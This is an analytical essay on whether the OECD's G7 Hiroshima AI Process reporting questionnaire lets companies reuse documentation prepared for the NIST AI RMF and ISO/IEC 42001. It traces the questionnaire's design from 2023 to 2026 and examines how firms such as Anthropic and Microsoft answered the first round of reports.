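# Interoperability of the OECD Hiroshima Reporting Framework with NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

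## The Code of Conduct, NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's common steps, 2022–2023

The Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is a voluntary public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs it for the G7. The framework is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on AI that the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Version 1.0 dates from February 2025 and version 2.0 from May 2026. Both build on a code of conduct that the G7 published on 30 October 2023.

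A large AI developer answering the G7's questionnaire probably already has risk documentation. It may follow the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. If the company can reuse the policies, test records and impact assessments it prepared for those, reporting takes little extra work. Otherwise, staff must write up the same work again for a report that is voluntary.

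Concern about duplication predates the questionnaire. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describes firms that do not know which frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. The OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability warned that if frameworks multiply without fitting together, trustworthy AI will be harder and more expensive for companies to implement, and rules about it will be less effective and harder to enforce.

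### Three documents and the paper each one produces

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code of Conduct) sets out 11 voluntary actions for developers of the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large general models that others adapt to many uses) and generative AI. The first two actions are to find and reduce risks before release and to keep looking for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. Action 3 is to report publicly on a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The remaining actions cover sharing information about incidents (4), risk management policies (5), security, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) (6), watermarks and other marks of origin for AI-generated content (7), safety research (8), work on problems such as climate and health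 (9), technical standards (10), and training data, personal data and intellectual property (11).

Much of the documentation that the Code of Conduct calls for is public and tied to particular products. Action 3 calls for a transparency report on every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the system's limits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Action 5 calls for developers to disclose their governance policies. Action 1 adds technical documentation that developers keep up to date, and lists dangers to consider, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves.

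Two of the actions allow developers to use existing frameworks. In Action 5, the G7 expects developers to "apply a risk management framework across the AI lifecycle", but does not specify which one. In Action 10, it encourages them to help develop and, "where appropriate", use international technical standards, for instance in testing methods, cybersecurity policies and public reporting. The Code does not mention NIST or ISO. The G7 also promised to work with the OECD and others on "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to hold organisations to the actions, which led to the Reporting Framework.

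NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Of its four functions, Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and Map covers the setting in which a system will work and the risks that arise there. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome. Under Measure 2.1, for example, test sets, metrics and details about testing tools "are documented". Many other subcategories also end with the word "documented". Companies decide how to reach each outcome and in what form to keep the record, and a companion Playbook offers suggestions.

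Companies and researchers can also write profiles, which adapt the framework to a sector or technology. NIST published its own Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives developers of large general-purpose models guidance under each of the four functions. Two companies can therefore both follow the NIST AI RMF in good faith and produce very different documentation, and NIST issues no certificate that would make it more uniform.

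The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a stricter document, in December 2023. It is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, checks and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Crosswalk*, a mapping for financial firms, describes this structure as the plan-do-check-act cycle used in older ISO standards such as ISO 27001 on information security.

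Annex A then lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, suppliers and incident reporting, and Annex B gives guidance on putting each into practice. A company assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and records its reasons for including or leaving out each one in a statement of applicability. An outside auditor can check the whole system and certify it. The company ends up with many internal documents (a scope statement, an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability, internal audit reports and records of management reviews) and one short public document, the certificate, which covers the management system but not the safety of any particular model.

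Neither AI RMF 1.0 nor ISO/IEC 42001:2023 seems to have been replaced by a new edition. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (August 2026) and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (November 2026) both still cite these versions, though this is indirect evidence. NIST does face pressure to revise its framework. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that it remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. So far, both texts have been supplemented by separate documents, the Generative AI Profile for NIST and the 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment for ISO.

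### What "interoperable" can mean

Officials and researchers use "interoperability" loosely. Faveri and colleagues define regulatory interoperability as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules", and treat harmonisation and similar terms as equivalent for their purposes. The differences matter to a company filling in a questionnaire, so it helps to separate three senses of interoperability.

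The weakest sense of interoperability is process alignment, in which two frameworks call for similar steps, so a company organised for one will find the other familiar. A stronger sense is document reuse, in which a company can answer one framework's questions with evidence it prepared for the other, perhaps with some editing but without new work. The strongest is recognition, in which whoever is in charge of one framework accepts compliance with another as meeting all or part of its requirements.

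Recognition is rare, but it does occur. *Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper on governing new technology, gives the example of the gold trade, where bullion markets and exchanges in London, Dubai, Istanbul and India all require traders to show that they apply the OECD's standards for responsible business. Traders can use the same evidence in several markets. The sections below test the Reporting Framework against each of the three senses of interoperability, because success in one is weak evidence of success in the next.

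### Define, assess, treat, govern

In slides from March 2022, before the Hiroshima Process existed, the OECD (2022) planned a risk assessment framework "to facilitate global interoperability", drawing on work in the EU, the United States and ISO. By December 2022, its slides included the four verbs it has used since.

The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023) set out the steps in full. In the first step, define, an organisation settles the system's scope and context, the people involved at each stage of its life, and the criteria for judging risk. In the second, assess, it identifies and analyses possible harms to individuals, groups and society, and estimates their likelihood and severity. The report notes that small risks can add up to a larger one. In the third, treat, the organisation stops, prevents or reduces harm in proportion to its likelihood and scope. The last step, govern,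 runs alongside the other three and involves building a culture of risk management, monitoring and documenting the process, and consulting people about it. The steps are meant to be repeated at every phase of the system's life, with the findings of each feeding into the others.

The OECD drew the common steps from the NIST AI RMF, ISO 31000 (ISO's risk management standard, which is not specific to AI), its own guidance on business due diligence, and other sources. It then used the steps to compare frameworks, including NIST's and ISO's. Because the steps were partly based on NIST's and ISO's work, those two organizations' frameworks were almost guaranteed to fit well. Places where the fit was poor, and results for frameworks the steps were not based on, would be more informative.

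The expert group planned the comparison in five stages. It would first map existing and emerging frameworks to the four steps, then take stock of differences in concepts and terms one level below those steps. The last three stages would cover good practice on due diligence, a study of whether certification schemes align with OECD standards, and an online tool for comparing frameworks. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (Caira, 2023), which presented the project in July, reported from the first mapping that the main frameworks generally followed the four steps and that most of the differences fell under the govern step.

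The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* appeared on 7 November 2023, eight days after the Code of Conduct. It concludes in its abstract that all the frameworks examined follow "a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent risk management process". The process is similar across all of the frameworks, but functionally equivalent only in some parts of some of them.

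*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a paper on quality management for high-risk AI, describes the comparison in more detail. The comparison covered, among others, the NIST AI RMF, the ISO standard ISO/IEC 23894, and the risk management duties for high-risk systems in Article 9 of the EU's 2023 draft AI Act. NIST's framework and the ISO standards mapped closely to the four steps. The AI Act differed in that it sorts systems into four levels of risk and concentrates its requirements on the high-risk ones. It also seemed to lack some of the measures under the "govern" step, such as consulting stakeholders and making risk management part of the organisation's culture.

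The OECD later summarised the differences in *Steering AI's Future* as the order of operations, target audience, scope of risks and terminology, and repeated that most of them concern the "govern" step. The two accounts suggest that the gap in this step is partly between a law and a set of voluntary frameworks. The gap between NIST and ISO there may be smaller than the headline finding implies.

The texts correspond roughly as follows. The comparison includes the Code of Conduct, although the G7 did not organise it by these steps.

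| OECD step | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | Clause 4 (context and scope) | No separate action |
| Assess | Measure, and part of Map | Clauses 6.1.2, 6.1.4, 8.2 and 8.4 (risk and impact assessment) | Actions 1 and 2 |
| Treat | Manage | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 (risk treatment), with the Annex A controls | Actions 1, 2, 6, 7 and 11 |
| Govern | Govern | Clauses 5, 7, 9 and 10 (leadership, support, evaluation, improvement) | Actions 3, 4 and 5 |

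Even at this general level, the frameworks do not match exactly. The OECD's scheme puts estimating the likelihood and size of a harm under "assess", while NIST puts it under Map, as outcome Map 5.1. Safety research, work on global challenges and the development of standards (Actions 8 to 10) have no obvious place in a risk management cycle.

### Did the comparison cover ISO/IEC 42001?

The OECD's comparison cannot have covered the published ISO/IEC 42001, which came out a month after the paper. The OECD could have used the final draft that circulated in 2023, but neither Elia and colleagues nor the OECD's later summary names ISO/IEC 42001, in draft or otherwise, among the frameworks compared. The ISO document that both name is ISO/IEC 23894, and Elia and colleagues discuss 42001 separately, as a standard for quality management. A draft may still have informed the work in some smaller way.

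ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a whole management system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also notes that the two have different objectives. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, notes that organisations can adapt ISO/IEC 23894 to their own context and should use it alongside ISO 31000. ISO 31000 was one of the sources of the four steps, which largely explains why ISO/IEC 23894 fits them closely.

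Some of the finding still applies to ISO/IEC 42001. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 cover risk assessment and risk treatment, and the process is recognisably the same. A management system standard also adds internal audit, management review, document control and the statement of applicability. Nearly all of these additions fall under "govern", where the OECD found most of the differences. The guideposts paper is therefore decent evidence that ISO's approach to AI risk follows the common steps, but much weaker evidence about ISO/IEC 42001, the standard companies get certified to.

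### From similar steps to shared documents

If the process alignment is complete, how much of its ISO/IEC 42001 certification file could a company use to report on the Code of Conduct?

An organization that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of its documentation to report on Action 5 of the Code of Conduct. The standard requires an AI policy, assigned roles and a method for assessing and treating risks, and a description of these is most of what the G7 wants disclosed. An editor could turn the internal documents into a public account in reasonable time.

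Action 3 is harder because readers of a transparency report want to know what the red team found in one named model. The auditor will have seen that the company has a process for verifying and validating its systems, and perhaps a sample of the records. The internal file may contain the red team's findings, but the company wrote it for engineers and auditors under confidentiality, and it may cover dozens of systems, while the Code concerns only the most advanced. A firm could also run a sound impact assessment for a hiring tool or a credit model for years without asking whether a system helps someone build a biological weapon, a question that comes first on the Code's list. NIST's Generative AI Profile includes such risks, so a company that uses it starts closer to the Code than one that uses only the general framework.

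The OECD notes in the glossary to its 2026 due diligence guidance for AI that NIST and ISO 31000 count both good and bad consequences as risk, while its own business standards count only harm to people, society and the environment, including harm a company is linked to through its business partners. Risk registers that use different definitions may therefore list different things, even if they have the same title.

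Recognition is even further off, as the AI Act shows. The OECD found that Article 9 of the Act broadly follows the common steps. Yet in a document on standards quoted by Elia and colleagues, the European Commission describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act", though it allows that new European standards could borrow some of ISO/IEC 42001's clauses. The OECD likewise says the table of related provisions in its 2026 guidance is "not an equivalency framework".

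### The crosswalk between NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

A more detailed tool exists for one pair of documents, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST hosts a crosswalk between them, which is a table that pairs items in one framework with matching items in the other. Microsoft supplied it, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, though it is often taken for NIST's own work. NIST staff review such submissions before posting them, but the agency states that a listing does not mean that it endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

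Microsoft mapped the NIST framework, outcome by outcome, to the final draft of the ISO standard. All 72 outcomes have at least one ISO entry, and all 38 items in Annex B, which mirror the Annex A controls, appear at least once. A few certifiable clauses are missing from the mapping, including clause 4.2 on the needs of interested parties and clause 8.1 on operational planning and control.

The pairs vary widely in strength, however, and the table doesn't rate how well they match. NIST's outcome on risk treatment (Manage 1.3) is paired with ISO's clause on the same subject. But the outcome on shutting down old AI systems safely (Govern 1.7) is paired only with the ISO item on operation and monitoring, and the outcome on protecting human subjects in evaluations (Measure 2.2) only with the general item on verification and validation. One ISO item, on assessing a system's impact on individuals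 and groups, is paired with 16 different NIST outcomes, from the diversity of the team to the documentation of leftover risk. A single impact assessment is unlikely to satisfy all 16. The table also contains slips, listing Govern 5.2 twice with different pairings and labeling item B.2.2 "AI policy" in most rows but "Customers" in one.

A compliance officer can still use it as an index. It shows an officer with an ISO file and a NIST question which folder to open first. That is more than the guideposts paper offers, and it is a first step toward reusing documents. The officer still has to read the folder to find out whether it contains an answer.

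NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) came out as a draft with the AI RMF. INCITS, the US committee for information technology standards, replaced it in August 2025 and added a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005 on the same day. The revised ISO/IEC 23894 table on NIST's site (2025) pairs whole functions with clauses, for instance Govern with ISO's clauses on leadership, integration and evaluation. NIST lists no such update for the ISO/IEC 42001 table and no crosswalk to the Code of Conduct. A company that wants to reuse its NIST or ISO answers for the G7's actions therefore has to match them itself.

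## Designing the questionnaire, 2024 to February 2025

When the G7 turned the Code of Conduct into a questionnaire in 2024, it had a chance to do some of this matching for companies. The draft it tested that summer helped a little, and the final version kept less of that help.

### The G7's request and the task force

At a March 2024 meeting in Verona and Trento under Italy's presidency, the G7's industry, technology and digital ministers called for a way to monitor the Code. According to their *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), the mechanism was meant to make developers more accountable and show whether the Code has any effect. In a separate passage, the ministers also called for interoperability between AI governance frameworks, while accepting that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". The declaration did not require the mechanism to fit NIST's framework or ISO's standards.

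The OECD prepared the draft with help from a task force of 17 organisations, listed in its paper *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Most were companies, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others included the French testing laboratory LNE and the non-profit SaferAI. Neither NIST nor ISO is on the list. But Microsoft had supplied the crosswalk between the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, so at least one member knew both texts in detail.

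### The pilot questionnaire

The pilot ran until 6 September 2024. The Italian G7 Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July, while the G7 ministers' statement of October 2024 gives it as 19 July. Twenty organisations from 10 countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. None came from France or Italy, although both countries had organisations on the task force. When it announced the pilot, the OECD (2024) suggested that a common framework could "simplify reporting for organisations operating in multiple jurisdictions".

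The questionnaire, the OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024), went through the Code action by action, with the text of each action above the questions about it. It had 53 numbered questions, some of which were multiple choice and many of which had follow-ups.

The questionnaire had a field for links to public documents after each of the 11 actions. The OECD's examples for Action 1 included safety frameworks and responsible scaling policies, in which developers set out the safeguards they will need as their models become more capable. Its examples for Action 5 included "policies outlining adoption of risk management frameworks". A company that had published an account of how it applies the NIST AI RMF could have linked to it.

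Action 10 had its own section, "International Interoperability and Standards". The OECD asked whether the organisation helped to develop standards, and whether it had "adopted international technical standards relating to AI" and, if so, which ones. It also asked about the use of standards in testing, marking AI-generated content, cybersecurity and public reporting. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have named it here. The NIST AI RMF fitted less well, because it is a national framework and arguably not an international technical standard, though a company could still have mentioned it under Action 5. In an optional section at the end, companies could describe their work under related voluntary initiatives.

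The questionnaire was still far from a crosswalk. The OECD did not indicate which ISO clause or NIST outcome might answer which question, and a certified company had to answer as many questions as any other. But once the answers were public, a reader could see from the replies to "which ones?" which standards developers relied on, and follow the links to some of the evidence.

### What the participants wanted

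The pilot answers stayed confidential, so only the OECD's summary of the feedback is public. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (December 2024) reports that 14 organisations wanted repetitive questions merged, 13 wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points or hyperlinks, and 12 wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked for explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks".

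Only six of the 20 participants asked for better alignment with other voluntary reporting mechanisms, to make the form easier to complete. The summary gives two examples, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the White House AI Voluntary Commitments, which are both sets of public pledges by AI companies. It does not mention NIST or ISO. Participants may have cared more about avoiding duplicate reporting on similar pledges than about reusing certification documents. ISO/IEC 42001 was less than a year old at the time, so few participants can have held a certificate. Some may have raised NIST or ISO in comments that the summary left out.

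### The mapping that the G7 promised

In its overview of 15 October 2024, the Italian G7 Presidency set out the work for the rest of the year. The G7 would first map existing AI reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication and streamline efforts, where possible", then use the mapping to find ways to shorten the questionnaire while keeping it in line with the Code. It also planned an online form and a brand for organisations that took part.

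Neither the G7 nor the OECD appears to have published the mapping. The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024), which announced on 23 December that the text was finished, covers the pilot and the coming online form but does not mention a mapping. The OECD's launch announcements of February 2025 do not mention one either. Officials may have made one for internal use. The final questionnaire is shorter than the draft, which could be a result of such a mapping, but the 14 complaints about repetition would explain it just as well.

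There is also some indirect evidence from later that no mapping was available. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, recommended "deeper analysis of how the framework fits into existing governance mechanisms". They would have had less reason to ask for this if a mapping had been available.

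Even a published mapping might not have helped a company that already had ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST AI RMF documentation. The promise covered *reporting* frameworks, and these two are frameworks for managing risk. A mapping limited to public pledges and transparency reports would have met the six participants' request without including either of them.

The G7 could have commissioned a comparison of this kind for the Code, since similar ones were being made at the time. NIST lists an April 2024 crosswalk of terms between its framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and one with a Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI dated 23 December 2024, the day Italy announced the finished questionnaire. NIST also hosts another crosswalk comparing the concepts in its framework and the Japanese guidelines, with a column for notable similarities and differences.

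Outside the G7, Howell and Ifayemi compared the documentation requirements of eight frameworks, including the Code of Conduct, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI. They found no significant conflicts so far, because the frameworks contained so little detail about the form and content of the documents. They expected conflicts to become more likely as more detailed rules arrived, especially under the EU's AI Act, and urged the G7 to specify the Code's documents more closely and in step with the EU's codes of practice. If a framework barely describes the document it requires, a compliance officer's existing document is unlikely to contradict it, but the officer cannot tell whether that document is good enough.

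### What changed in version 1.0

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, version 1.0 of the questionnaire, has 39 questions in seven themes. The OECD tagged each theme with the Code actions it covers.

| Theme | Questions | Code actions | Question on standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 1g |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | None |
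| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | None |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 4h |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | 5b |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | None |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | None |

The form shrank by less than the drop from 53 questions to 39 suggests, because some questions cover several topics or have several parts. Question 1e, for instance, combines questions about risk metrics, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and rewards for people who disclose them, and question 2g on security has five parts. More significantly, the OECD removed the multiple-choice questions, the link field after each action, the section on related voluntary initiatives, the separate section on standards and a question about complying with laws in different jurisdictions.

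Three questions now cover standards. In 1g, the OECD asks whether the organisation helps to develop or uses "international technical standards or best practices" for identifying and evaluating risks. Question 4h covers the use of standards or best practices for "AI risk management and governance policies", and the second half of 5b covers their use for marking AI-generated content. No question mentions NIST, ISO or any clause of their documents.

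The OECD tagged five themes with Action 10, but theme 2, on information security, and theme 3, on public reporting, contain no question about standards. The Code encourages developers to use standards in both areas, and the pilot had asked about both. Information security is also where a company is most likely to have an older ISO certificate, under ISO 27001.

### What a respondent had to show

Question 4h comes closest in version 1.0 to asking about ISO/IEC 42001. A company with a certificate covering all its model development can truthfully answer yes, and so can a company that follows a short set of good practices from its trade association. Question 1g is looser still, since a company can answer yes because an employee sits on a standards committee, even if it uses no standard itself.

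The form allows written explanations, so the certified company could name its certificate. But it has no question about which standard the company follows, which products or departments the certificate covers, or who carried out the audit and when. For the NIST AI RMF, it would have been useful to ask which profile the company applies and where it has documented the results, but Version 1.0 has no such question either.

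The OECD did little checking. Under its rules for version 1.0, it confirms that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Companies attest that their answers are accurate. The OECD may ask for further non-public information and may delist a company whose conduct does not match its report. Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, explained to prospective participants that a listing would be neither an endorsement nor a certification of compliance with the Code. An ISO auditor does look at records, so a certificate could have given readers some outside evidence for part of a report, and the OECD could have asked for one with almost no extra effort.

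Version 1.0 made reuse easier in one respect. In the pilot, the OECD listed the dangers in Action 1 and asked companies how they identified them. For version 1.0, it dropped the list and asked more generally how the organisation classifies risks (1a) and how it identifies "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" (1b). A summary of an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 risk procedure would answer both questions, but a developer can now complete the whole theme on risk identification without discussing the dangers that the Code puts first.

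Theme 3 is more demanding. In question 3a, the OECD asks whether a company's public documents include the system's limitations and the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming. As with Action 3 itself, an unpublished certification file is of little use here. The OECD also told companies to leave confidential and proprietary data out of their answers.

The same instructions give an estimate of three to four hours for completing the form, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". That is realistic only if a company already has most of the material and just has to summarise it. The OECD evidently expected companies to reuse some existing material, even though version 1.0 contains no guidance on doing so.

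### The launch claims

The OECD launched version 1.0 on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had pledged to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese firms. In its press release, the OECD (2025) described the framework as aligned with "multiple risk management systems, including the Hiroshima Code of Conduct", and presented interoperability as an aim. The only system it named was the Code, and alignment with the Code was to be expected because the questionnaire is about it.

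The OECD's blog post *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) went further, saying the framework "reduces redundancy in reporting requirements". No company had yet filed a report, so this was at best a prediction. The OECD's page about the Hiroshima process also says the framework "interoperates" with risk management frameworks, without naming any. Bogen and colleagues later wrote that the framework was meant to prevent duplication by encouraging alignment with multiple risk management systems. Their wording is close to the OECD's, and they cite no feature of the questionnaire in support, so their claim is weak evidence that the design prevented duplication.

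The claim is strongest on process alignment. Themes 1, 2 and 4 cover assessing risks, treating them and governing the process, much like the common guideposts, and a company organised around NIST's functions or ISO's clauses would recognise them. Companies could reuse documents, but each had to work out which document answered which question. There was no recognition of certificates, as the OECD's rules required every organisation to answer all the questions.

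### Were open questions the right choice?

There is a good case for leaving the questions open. A Japanese company that follows its government's guidelines, an American one that uses the NIST AI RMF and a start-up with no formal framework can all fill in the same form. The G7 does not have to favour one member's framework or update the form whenever a standard changes. Bogen and colleagues also credit the open format with letting organisations of different sizes, countries and business models take part, where a single template might have been irrelevant or misleading for some.

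However, open questions leave each company to work out how they match the standards. A firm with ISO/IEC 42001 documentation has to compare the questions with the standard's clauses and controls, and the next firm has to repeat the work, perhaps with different results. The people Bogen and colleagues consulted thought that deciding what to include could put companies off. Small firms have the fewest staff to spare for it. Readers also cannot easily compare two companies that describe similar practices in different terms.

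The arguments for openness seem right, but they do not justify removing the pilot's section on standards. "If so, which ones?" is also an open question. It favours no framework, and a company without one can answer no to the question before it. The link fields were just as neutral, and 13 of the pilot's participants had asked for more flexible formatting, including hyperlinks. The OECD could have merged the repetitive questions and kept these two features, which would have added perhaps a few minutes to the time needed to complete the form. Instead, a 2025 report mentioned ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF only if the company thought to bring it up, and the OECD did not add tick-boxes until version 2.0.

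## What companies reused in the first reports, 2025 to January 2026

Companies answered version 1.0 largely from existing documents. Most of these seem to have been their own policies and transparency pages, with little sign of files prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF.

Organisations had submitted 19 reports by 23 April 2025, according to the OECD's dated list, and the OECD published them together around the end of that month. Five more followed by late November, including Amazon's and Hitachi's. Infosys, the first Indian participant, brought the first-round total to 25 in December. Bogen and colleagues count nine organisations from Japan and seven from the United States among the first 24. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that helped design the questionnaire submitted a report. Meta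 and Mistral AI did not.

### The OECD's analysis

In September 2025 the OECD analysed the 20 reports it had by then. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers risk management, transparency, governance, the marking of AI-generated content and safety research. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, presents ten findings.

The first of the summary's ten findings is that organisations' approaches to classifying risk generally align with frameworks "such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act". The summary does not mention NIST or ISO and gives no figures for the use of any standard. The findings mention standards only as something organisations help to write, for example on marking AI-generated content. Question 1g is worded so loosely that any count would have been unreliable.

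Alignment with the OECD AI Principles is also weak evidence of reuse, because the principles are so broad that a company can follow them without having prepared any documents for them. The tenth finding is more informative. Participants asked for "stronger alignment with national and international initiatives" seven months after the OECD launched the framework as a way to reduce redundant reporting.

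### How Anthropic and Microsoft answered

Anthropic and Microsoft handled the questions on standards very differently in their April 2025 reports. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 10 pages long, and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 60, the longest of the round.

Anthropic answered question 1g, on standards for identifying and evaluating risks, with one sentence referring readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website about its safety practices. For question 4h, on standards for risk management and governance policies, it pointed to the same section, to its Responsible Scaling Policy and to a separate Trust Center for its "compliance and security certifications". Anthropic named no standard in either answer, so readers have to open the Trust Center to learn whether ISO/IEC 42001 is among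 the certifications.

Microsoft wrote several paragraphs in reply to question 1g. It described itself as a key contributor to ISO/IEC 42001 and reported that it had obtained certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in early 2025. It also listed four ISO standards that it uses for cybersecurity. Its only comment there on the NIST AI RMF was that it had given feedback on drafts. But its answers to other questions describe efforts to "map, measure, manage, and govern risks", which are NIST's four functions. A reader who already knows the NIST framework can easily see here how its process fits the OECD's questions.

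Reusing the documents behind a certificate goes much further than citing it. Microsoft says on its Tech Community site that it mapped every Annex A control of ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing practices for Microsoft 365 Copilot and explained in writing how it meets each one. Parts of those explanations could probably be reused to answer some of the OECD's questions, but they follow the order of ISO's controls and cover one product, while the OECD's questions are about the whole organisation.

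Four Microsoft staff list other sources for the company's report in their contribution to a handbook for companies preparing reports, which researchers in Japan published in November 2025. The sources are three Microsoft documents: the Frontier Governance Framework, the Responsible AI Transparency Report and the Responsible AI Standard. In its answer on classifying risks, Microsoft used the Frontier Governance Framework's list of dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and offensive hacking, although version 1.0 of the reporting framework no longer asked about these by name. A general ISO file might have lacked such a list.

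Two large American developers are too small a sample for judging all 25 organisations. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 of the reports and found other patterns. Some small developers wrote in the style of an audit, explicitly cited several standards, and used the breadth of their compliance to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed substantive answers with promotion. Many smaller developers gave detailed answers on risk assessment and testing but wrote little about governance, where ISO/IEC 42001 documentation would have helped them most.

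Telecommunications and IT services firms, including several Japanese participants, described AI governance as part of their existing company-wide risk management. They wrote about ethics committees, security protocols, legal review and compliance with national rules, but said little about the risks of the most advanced models. This is broadly consistent with companies reusing general risk documentation for a code about advanced AI.

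### Links that replace answers

The January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues has the best evidence on how companies reused their documents. The team reviewed the 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and practitioners at AI companies. The survey does not represent AI companies in general, because the team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. The findings on links are more reliable because they come from the reports themselves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, one of the two institutions behind the study.

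The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them linked extensively to outside material. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between organisations that answered questions in the report and added links for more detail, and those that gave links in place of substantive answers. Other organisations wrote nearly everything into the report and linked to very little. Large firms with a lot of published material tended to link heavily, while smaller firms with less published material tended to answer more directly.

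Anthropic's report is a clear case of replacement, because 33 of its 39 answers do little more than direct the reader to another Anthropic page. This must have saved the company a good deal of writing, but it makes the report harder to compare with others. For example, one part of the five-part question on information security asks how often the organisation reviews its security measures. Microsoft replied that it reviews its security standards at least once a year. Anthropic answered all five parts with one pointer to two sections of its Hub. Anyone comparing the two companies has to search those sections for the matching fact, and may not find it, because Anthropic did not write them to answer the OECD's question.

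Links also allow a report's content to change after publication. For data quality and bias, Anthropic referred readers to its Hub for "the latest information", so its answer changes whenever it updates the page. Someone reading the April 2025 report a year later may find material about a different model. This suits customers who want current information, but it is a problem for researchers who want to know what the company disclosed in 2025 or whether its practices have improved since.

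The documents companies reused also covered different subjects. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 organisations that reported on company-wide practices, 10 that combined these with documentation of particular models, and one that took a more model-specific approach. Readers cannot compare a corporate risk policy with a model's test results, though both are reasonable to reuse. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, although they had the means to give more, because they could point to documents they had already published.

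Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the form, even if they copy and paste from existing sources, and briefly explain what each link contains. This seems right, because it would keep most of the benefit of reuse. Pasting a paragraph takes a few minutes longer than linking to it, but preserves the answer as it stood on that date. It also makes reports longer, particularly when the questions overlap. Microsoft, for example, used nearly the same passage about testing audio features in its answers on identifying risks and on acting on test results. About a third of the organisations avoided such repetition by referring back to their own earlier answers.

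### Three to four hours?

On its page for the later trial, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD again estimated that the form would take three to four hours. It also offered a blank Word version for companies that needed to circulate the questions internally.

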